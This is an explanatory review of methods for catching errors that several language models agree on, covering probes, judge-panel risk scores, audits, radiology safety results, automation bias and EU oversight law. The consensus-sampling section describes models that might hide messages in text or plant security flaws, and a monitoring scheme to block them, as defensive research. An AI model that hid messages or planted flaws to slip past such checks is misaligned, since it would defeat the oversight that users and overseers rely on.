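Tan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if the model gave it under the least random setting and again in all 15 random samples. For example, one model always answered aluminum when asked for the lightest of the widely used structural metals. The right answer is magnesium, but the researchers found web pages with the same mistake.

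Larger models made fewer errors, but a greater share of those errors were self-consistent. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters made about 24,700 errors, of which 5 percent were self-consistent. A model with 70 billion parameters made about 12,000, of which 32 percent were self-consistent. As models improve, asking the same question again may therefore reveal a smaller share of their remaining mistakes.

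The researchers tested existing detectors on equal numbers of self-consistent and other errors. Semantic entropy, which groups a model's samples by meaning and measures how spread out they are, had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because the researchers selected self-consistent errors for never varying between samples, while some right answers did vary and so looked more likely to be wrong.

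Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75. A probe trained on marked answers from a different set of questions scored 0.69 to 0.79. To improve on this, Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and the answer, and trained another probe on that model's internal activity. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

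A weight of 0.5 worked well with every second model tested. The combined score reached 0.79 to 0.88 on a new set of questions, and 0.81 to 0.93 when training and test questions came from the same set. Larger second models helped more, as did models from a different family. The second model only has to process the answer once, which takes much less compute than generating several answers of its own.

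These are the best results of any method here, but they may not apply to an error that a whole panel shares. The researchers mostly used Qwen2.5-14B as the second model. When Qwen2.5-7B made a self-consistent error, the larger model made the same one 14 percent of the time on TriviaQA and 29 percent of the time on SciQ, a set of science questions. Most of the test cases were therefore errors that the second model did not fully share. The study doesn't report the AUROC for shared errors, which could be much lower.

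Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a version that needs no training. A second model reads the answer, and the researchers measure how unlikely it finds each token, the word or part of a word that models process one at a time:

surprise = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the second model assigns to each token of the answer. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.8 gives a surprise of 1.25, and a probability of 0.02 gives 50. In one example, the first model's output gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second model assigned that year a low probability.

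On MMLU, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But surprise rises sharply only when the second model doesn't share the error. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy, its AUROC was 0.42 on a set of trivia questions. Checking whether the second model gave a different answer worked about as well on MMLU and much better on school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.62 for surprise. Surprise is therefore mainly a way to approximate a second vote with less compute, and it adds little once the second model has answered and agreed with the first.

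### Testing a panel of judges

Language models often judge which of two responses is better, and several judges may vote. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) introduces a risk score for these verdicts that needs no answer key. The score uses the probability that each judge assigned to its choice, which can differ even when the votes are the same. On some tests, the judges also compare the responses again in reverse order or with different marking instructions.

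The researchers fit a statistical model to these probabilities:

log-odds that judge j prefers response A = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + noise

For each item i, qᵢ is the preference that the judges have in common. The other terms describe how strongly a judge follows that preference (aⱼ), the judge's general leaning towards A (bⱼ), and the effects of a change in conditions on all judges (δ_c) and on this one in particular (κⱼ_c). The score combines three signals from the model:

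- *Uncertainty* is high when the predicted preference is close to even.
- *Mismatch* is high when a judge's probability differs from the one predicted from the other judges. It also rises when the judge is unsure.
- *Sensitivity* is high when changing the order or the instructions would be expected to move the verdict a long way.

Each signal becomes a percentile, z, by comparison with a set of unmarked items. The risk score is then:

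risk = 1 − ∛((1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃))

In one of the paper's examples, four of five judges agreed on the wrong response. The percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, so the risk score was 1 − ∛(0.017 × 0.033 × 0.167), or about 0.95. One very high percentile is enough to produce a high score.

For the sensitivity signal, the model estimates the typical effect of each change across all items, then calculates how far that change would move a given item. The signal doesn't directly record whether judges changed their verdict on that item. If they did, their shared preference will tend to come out closer to even, which raises the risk score indirectly.

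Ba and colleagues tested the risk score on verdicts where at least 80 percent of the judges agreed. It separated right from wrong verdicts better than four simpler measures in all five sets of items, though the results for the two smallest sets were uncertain. They also compared items on which exactly the same judges had voted the same way, so vote counts could do no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). The risk score averaged 0.69 in this comparison, compared with 0.61 for the entropy of the judges' average probability and 0.62 for their average individual uncertainty. The comparison included split votes, so 0.69 is not an estimate for unanimous panels alone.

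Some of the errors found using the score may not be factual. In the set based on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbot responses, a verdict is "wrong" if it differs from a person's preference. The judges may be uncertain about the same comparisons that people would disagree on.

The score will also miss a bias that every judge shows with high confidence under all the conditions tested, because all three signals will be low. Using all the conditions also takes much more compute. On two sets, five judges gave 30 verdicts per item instead of 5.

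### Choosing a method

The results below come from different models, questions and kinds of agreement, so the methods can't be ranked by AUROC. Some methods that need no labels still need trained components or a batch of similar questions.

| Method | Access needed | Labels needed | Result | Transfer to new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing reasons (Wang and colleagues) | Written explanations | None | AUROC of 0.59–0.61 on unanimous answers | Similar on two medical tests |
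| Opposing documents (Wang and colleagues) | Text answers and a document search | None for the score, several hundred marked answers for an error limit | AUROC of 0.64–0.73 on unanimous answers | The error limit must be set again for each subject |
| Paired claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | Verdicts on a claim and its opposite | None | Proves 30–78% of shared errors in text verdicts, after adjusting for "yes" answers | Needs valid pairs for each subject |
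| Trained detector (Gorbett and colleagues) | Internal activity | Marked claims from the same subject | AUROC of 0.82 on jointly accepted claims | Falls to about 0.65 |
| Hesitation of two probes (Gorbett and colleagues) | Internal activity | Marked claims to train the probes | AUROC of 0.71–0.77 on jointly accepted claims | Varies between datasets |
| Cross-model probe (Tan and colleagues) | Internal activity of two models | Marked answers | AUROC of 0.81–0.93 on one model's repeated errors | 0.79–0.88 between trivia and science |
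| Second model's surprise (Gorbett and Jana) | Token probabilities from a second model | None | AUROC of 0.73 on all MMLU answers, little signal on shared errors | Weaker on school mathematics |
| Judge-panel risk score (Ba and colleagues) | Probability of each verdict | None, but many similar items | AUROC of 0.69 among identical votes | Fitted again for each set |

The choice of method often depends on how much of the model a supervisor can access. Companies that sell models through an online service generally don't expose the models' internal activity, which rules out the detector and both methods that use probes. A supervisor who sees only text can compare reasons, search for opposing documents or test paired claims. If the service also provides token probabilities, those are worth trying first, because they did nearly as well as the slower checks in the medical study.

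If an answer key exists for related facts, the supervisor can also test whether the model knows the surrounding subject. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) proposes a score that multiplies how often a model gives the expected answer by the geometric mean of its accuracy on neighboring questions. A model that always gives the expected answer, but gets three related questions right 100, 50 and 20 percent of the time, would score 1 × ∛(1 × 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.46. Without a key for the original question, the supervisor would have to use the agreed answer as the expected one. A low score would be a reason to doubt that answer, but a high score would not confirm it, because a model can know a subject well and still be wrong about one fact.

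## Designing oversight for high-stakes question answering

A common rule for using several models, or several samples from one model, is to accept an answer if they all agree and send the question to a person if they don't. Reviewers then spend their time on questions where the answers conflict, but nobody checks for unanimous errors.

Suppose a hospital puts 10,000 questions to the medical system that Wang and colleagues tested, and the system does as well as it did on the licensing exam. Its eight samples would agree immediately on 5,900 questions (59 percent), and about 790 of those answers (13.4 percent) would be wrong. The hospital would accept all 5,900 answers and send the other 4,100 questions to clinicians. Even if the clinicians made no mistakes, 7.9 percent of all the answers would be wrong.

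The same rule would give very different results with other panels and questions.

| Results applied to 10,000 questions | Sent to people | Accepted | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight samples from one small model, medical licensing exam | 4,100 | 5,900 | 790 |
| 15 models, multiple-choice questions on Colombian law | 6,720 | 3,280 | up to 160 |
| Four models, MATH-500 | 1,500 | 8,500 | 40 |

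The hospital can't tell from the votes which row it resembles, so it has to check some of the answers it would otherwise accept.

### Auditing a random sample of agreed answers

An auditor draws accepted answers at random and works out the right answer to each. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n audited answers contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 answers, that chance is 5 percent when p is 0.99 percent, so finding no errors puts the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate near 1 percent. For an error-free audit of n answers, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

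If the error rate is 13.4 percent, a sample of 21 audited answers has a 95 percent chance of including an error. Showing that the rate is low requires auditing far more answers, especially if the audit finds a mistake.

| Upper limit on the error rate | Answers needed if none is wrong | Answers needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

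At ten minutes per answer, auditing 300 answers takes 50 hours and auditing 3,000 takes 500 hours. An error rate limit of 1 percent would still allow 59 errors among the hospital's 5,900 accepted answers.

An audit measures errors but removes few of them. Checking 300 of the 5,900 answers would find about 40 of the 790 errors. An audit's result also applies only to the kind of questions in the sample. The system's unanimous answers were wrong twice as often in emergency medicine as on the exam as a whole, so an emergency department would need its own audit. The hospital should repeat the audit when it changes the model or the documents the model can search.

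The auditor should answer each question before seeing the models' answers, because a unanimous answer can sway the person checking it. Another language model could do the audit in less time, but it would tend to accept the errors it shares with the panel.

### Reviewing by harm as well as agreement

Some unanimous answers deserve review even when errors are rare, because a mistake would be so costly. Reviewing an answer is worthwhile if:

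error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × harm of an error > cost of a review

With an error rate of 13.4 percent and a perfect reviewer, review is worthwhile if the harm from an error is more than 7.5 times the burden of a review. If the reviewer catches only 40 percent of errors, the threshold rises to about 19 times. With that same reviewer and an audited error rate of 1 percent, it is 250 times. A missed cancer would easily exceed that threshold, but a misspelled drug name in an internal note probably wouldn't.

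It is hard to decide in advance which questions could lead to serious harm. The clinicians who rated wrong options in the earlier radiology study barely agreed. It's probably easier to base the rule on the type of decision, for example by having a person review every answer that could start, stop or delay a treatment.

### Harmful errors in RadSaFE-200

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a test called RadSaFE-200 for *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, which examines how harmful errors change with the way people use a model. The test has 200 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. Of these, 169 come from earlier sets and appear to be the ones that Farajiamiri and colleagues used, so the two studies aren't independent evidence.

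One radiologist labelled the options for each question, and a second labelled them without seeing the first radiologist's labels. A *high-risk error* is a wrong choice that could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. An *unsafe answer* is a more serious high-risk error that directly supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. A *contradiction* is an answer that conflicts with evidence a clinician wrote for the question. *Dangerous overconfidence* means that a model makes a high-risk error and scores at least 0.80 on self-consistency, a measure of how consistently it repeats its answers.

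The researchers ran 34 open models, with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, under six conditions:

- *Closed-book.* The model sees only the question and its options.
- *Clean evidence.* The model also reads a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer.
- *Conflict evidence.* This is the same explanation with one distracting or partly conflicting sentence added.
- *Standard retrieval.* Every model reads the same text from Radiopaedia, found with a single search.
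- *Agentic retrieval.* Every model reads the same structured report, which another system compiled from several searches.
- *Maximum context.* The researchers fill the model's input with as many retrieved passages as it can hold.

| Average of 34 models, % of questions | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Unsafe answers | Contradictions | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5 | 12.0 | 1.8 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
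| Clean evidence | 94.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 11.7 | 5.7 |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1 | 10.3 | 1.6 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Maximum context | 74.0 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 11.6 | 6.0 |

Clean evidence made all 34 models more accurate and cut high-risk errors from 12.0 to 2.6 percent. No hospital could reproduce this, because the clinician wrote the evidence to support an answer already known to be right. Wind and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

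The three conditions that a hospital could use helped much less. Maximum context took 50 percent longer than closed-book answering and barely improved accuracy. Agentic retrieval gave the best accuracy of the three, but dangerous overconfidence was no lower than in closed-book answering, falling in 14 models and rising in 18.

The title's claim that safety and accuracy diverge is only partly convincing. High-risk errors made up 40 to 47 percent of all errors in every condition, so they mostly fell when errors in general fell. The clearest exception is agentic retrieval, which was more accurate than standard retrieval but had a high-risk error rate 0.7 points higher, a difference of between one and two questions per model.

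Wind and colleagues also report that the condition explained 43 to 45 percent of the variation in accuracy and high-risk errors, compared with 8 to 9 percent for the model's family. Much of the condition's effect must come from the two conditions whose evidence pointed to the right answer, because average accuracy varied by less than five points among the other four.

Eight models answered the questions repeatedly under three of the conditions, most of them 20 times per question. Taking each model's most common answer changed average accuracy and the rate of high-risk errors by less than a percentage point. Self-consistency was also a poor warning sign, averaging 94.9 percent on right answers and 87.8 percent on high-risk errors in the closed-book condition.

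The high-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. In the closed-book setting, more than half the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. Those questions made up 7.5 percent of the test but accounted for about 46 percent of all high-risk errors. A supervisor who could recognize them beforehand could catch many of the errors by reviewing few questions, but the study ranked the questions using the answer key.

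All 34 models missed the worst question, number 54, which asked for a diagnosis in pediatric neuroradiology. Every model chose an option that contradicted the clinician's evidence, and 33 chose one labelled high-risk. The answer key listed B, and the most common wrong answer was A. The one choice that was not high-risk shows that the models didn't all pick the same option, although nearly all of them may have. All 34 also missed question 65, where 27 choices were high-risk and seven were not, so the models did not all agree there either. The answer key is worth rechecking for both questions.

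### Giving models separate evidence

Wind and colleagues also tested four panels of three models and counted the questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer. One panel combined Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek panel, 200 questions | Closed-book | Standard retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the vote got wrong | 29 | 26 |
| All three models gave the same wrong answer | 14 | 18 |
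| Errors that came with some disagreement | 15 | 8 |

The shared document made this panel slightly more accurate, but a disagreement check could catch fewer of its errors. This pattern did not hold for every panel. Unanimous errors fell from 15 to 11 in a panel of three Qwen models, and the average across the four panels rose only from 5.9 to 6.5 percent, or about one question.

One remedy is to have each model do its own search, preferably in a different document collection, so that one misleading document is less likely to reach all of them. The searches may still all lead to the same article. None of these studies compares separate searches with a shared one, so the benefit is unproven. Separate searches also cost more, and some models will get worse documents. The models will probably disagree more often too, which sends more questions to people.

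### Checks that are not language models

Overseers can check some answers with conventional software, which won't reproduce a language model's misconceptions. It can recompute a dose or a clinical score, convert units, run a program against tests, or look up a drug interaction in a database. In law, a search of the official register would show whether a cited provision exists.

These checks take little effort to run once someone has built them, but each covers only a narrow kind of question. A register can confirm that an article of law exists, but not that it supports the answer. A dose calculator will return the wrong dose if a model gives it the wrong weight. None of these checks would have helped much with the fat necrosis case, which required judgement about what a scan description meant.

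### Abstaining on suspicious agreement

The hospital could also withhold unanimous answers that look suspicious and send them to a clinician. A rule outside the model needs to decide which answers to withhold, because models can't be relied on to do this themselves. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 research in which leading models almost never declined to answer when they should have, and training in reasoning made this worse.

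Wang and colleagues' abstention rule handles three groups of questions differently. It refers every question on which the samples never agree. For questions on which the samples disagree at first but later agree, it uses their average agreement across the rounds. For immediately unanimous answers, it combines the comparison of reasons with the opposing-documents test. The table applies their results for the unanimous group to the hospital's 5,900 answers, assuming that clinicians recognize every error they review.

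| Unanimous answers that clinicians review | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 790 |
| A random audit | 300 | 40 | 750 |
| Answers that opposing documents overturned | 320 | 110 | 680 |
| Answers that the abstention rule withheld, with a 15% error limit | 2,640 | 500 | 290 |
| A random sample of the same size | 2,640 | 350 | 440 |
| All of them | 5,900 | 790 | 0 |

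The abstention rule catches about 150 more errors than reviewing the same number of answers at random. This is a useful gain, but most of the benefit comes from having people review 2,640 more answers. The opposing-documents test takes about three reviews for each error it catches, compared with five for the abstention rule and more than seven for random review, but it misses most of the errors.

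### Consensus as a safeguard

Agreement can provide a guarantee if the danger comes from a minority of the models. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) consider a group in which some models may be faulty or malicious. A bad model might hide a message in ordinary text or plant a security flaw in a program, and inspecting the output cannot reliably detect either. Their method returns only outputs that several models could have produced.

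The user has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which, and chooses a maximum number of rounds, R. In each round, the algorithm:

1. picks a model at random and draws a response from it;
2. asks every model how likely it was to give that response;
3. returns the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these likelihoods divided by the average of all k.

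If it has returned nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

The proof of the guarantee is short. The chance of drawing a particular response is the average of all k likelihoods. Multiplying this by the chance of returning it leaves only the average of the s lowest, which can't exceed the average for any s models, including the safest ones. Adding up all the unsafe responses and all the rounds gives:

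chance of an unsafe output ≤ R × average chance for the safest s models

This holds for any prompt and any definition of "unsafe", and nobody has to write the definition down.

Suppose one of five models gives a harmful response 90 percent of the time and the other four each give it 0.1 percent of the time. Picking a model at random would produce the harmful response 18 percent of the time. With s = 3 and R = 10, consensus sampling would produce it at most 1 percent of the time.

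Now suppose that all five models give the same wrong answer 90 percent of the time. The average of the three lowest likelihoods equals the average of all five, so the algorithm returns the wrong answer the first time it draws it. The formula still holds, but its upper limit of 10 × 0.9 = 9 is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no protection when all the models are unsafe. It protects only against mistakes confined to a minority of the models.

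The algorithm needs each model's probability for any given response, which many online services don't provide. It abstains often unless the safe models give the same responses with similar probabilities, and even harmless models may overlap very little. If most models are safe and overlap enough, extra rounds quickly reduce abstention, but each one raises the upper bound on risk. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so the risk can build up over repeated use.

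### Whether a human reviewer catches the error

Every rule that refers questions to people depends on those people noticing mistakes. Qazi and co-authors tested whether physicians do in a randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

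Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9 percent with the original advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right 90.5 percent of the time with the original advice and 76.1 percent with the flawed advice. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

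Only half the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases may have been closer to 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't separate the effect of seeing wrong recommendations from the effect of not seeing correct ones. It shows that physicians often failed to correct the errors, but not that they would have been right on their own.

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to make the errors easier to notice. They gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only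 the advice, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

This is good evidence that a second opinion can help a reviewer catch one model's errors. But the researchers had inserted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. If all the models made the same error, the physician would probably see a green light next to a wrong answer.

Citations may also make people rely more on a model's answer whether or not it is correct. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they were more likely to adopt correct advice but much less likely to resist incorrect advice. They made these judgments themselves, so some may have called a source supportive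 because they already believed the answer.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong.

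Other studies report far less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent) and used AI advice to correct a mistake in 29. In a trial for *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after AI advice in only 0.6 percent of observations. These percentages measure how often advice did harm across all cases, including those in which the AI was right. A supervisor choosing a safeguard also needs to know how often people reject a wrong answer.

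### Whether agreement makes people less careful

Several experiments suggest that agreement between AI systems raises people's trust. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people became more confident after a unanimous panel of three AI advisers and less confident after a split one. Three advisers improved people's accuracy on two of three tasks compared with one adviser, but five brought no significant gain over one. Following a unanimous panel was usually sensible, because the advisers were more often right when they agreed.

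*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether the separate verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. Yet seeing the separate verdicts agree made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions, so displaying a disagreement may not make a reviewer check more carefully.

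Experts are also susceptible to wrong answers that AI systems agree on. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with two AI systems. Each team gave its own answer, saw both systems' answers, and then made a final choice. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion 1.7 percent of the time overall, but more than 10 percent of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

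The researchers also watched recordings to see why teams changed their answers. Teams made 54.8 percent of their revisions because the AI systems agreed, and the paper reports that all of these revisions were correct. That is hard to reconcile with the 10 percent figure, unless teams gave other reasons when they switched to a wrong answer that both systems had suggested.

The table shows how often people were right despite wrong advice. The tasks differ, and some rows count only people who started with the right answer, so comparisons are safest within a study.

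| Reviewers | Wrong advice came from | Right despite the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading mammograms | A supposed AI system | 20% (inexperienced) to 46% (very experienced) |
| Physicians | A language model, without a supporting citation | 92% |
| Physicians | A language model, with a supporting citation | 35% |
| People judging car prices | An AI system, overall verdict only | 42% |
| People judging car prices | An AI system, separate verdicts shown | 36% |
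| Online participants | Three AI advisers, unanimous | 21–42% |
| Online participants | Three AI advisers, one dissenting | 60–75% |

If clinicians caught 40 percent of errors, about 470 of the hospital's 790 would remain after they had read all 5,900 unanimous answers. None of these experiments tested doctors or lawyers on wrong answers that several language models had independently agreed on, so the share of such errors that reviewers in a hospital or law firm would catch is unknown.

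Hiding the vote from reviewers until they have written down their own answer is a sensible precaution, though it takes longer because they have to work through the whole question. It isn't enough if reviewers can change their answers afterwards, since the trivia players and the participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study had all committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The hospital could keep the reviewer's first answer on record and have another clinician settle any disagreement between that answer and the models' answer.

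### What the law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 14(4)(b) requires oversight measures to enable people to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the Act.

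These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force by late July 2026, delayed many of the obligations for high-risk systems. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, which lists uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

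Article 14 does not mention agreement between several systems, so a provider could meet the awareness requirement without telling reviewers that a unanimous panel can be wrong. Awareness alone may also achieve little. The physicians in the first Qazi trial had trained in evaluating AI output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. With some exceptions, for example in law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. A hospital could adopt the same rule for its most dangerous decisions, but the two clinicians would need to decide without seeing the panel's answer. Otherwise, the same unanimous error could mislead both.
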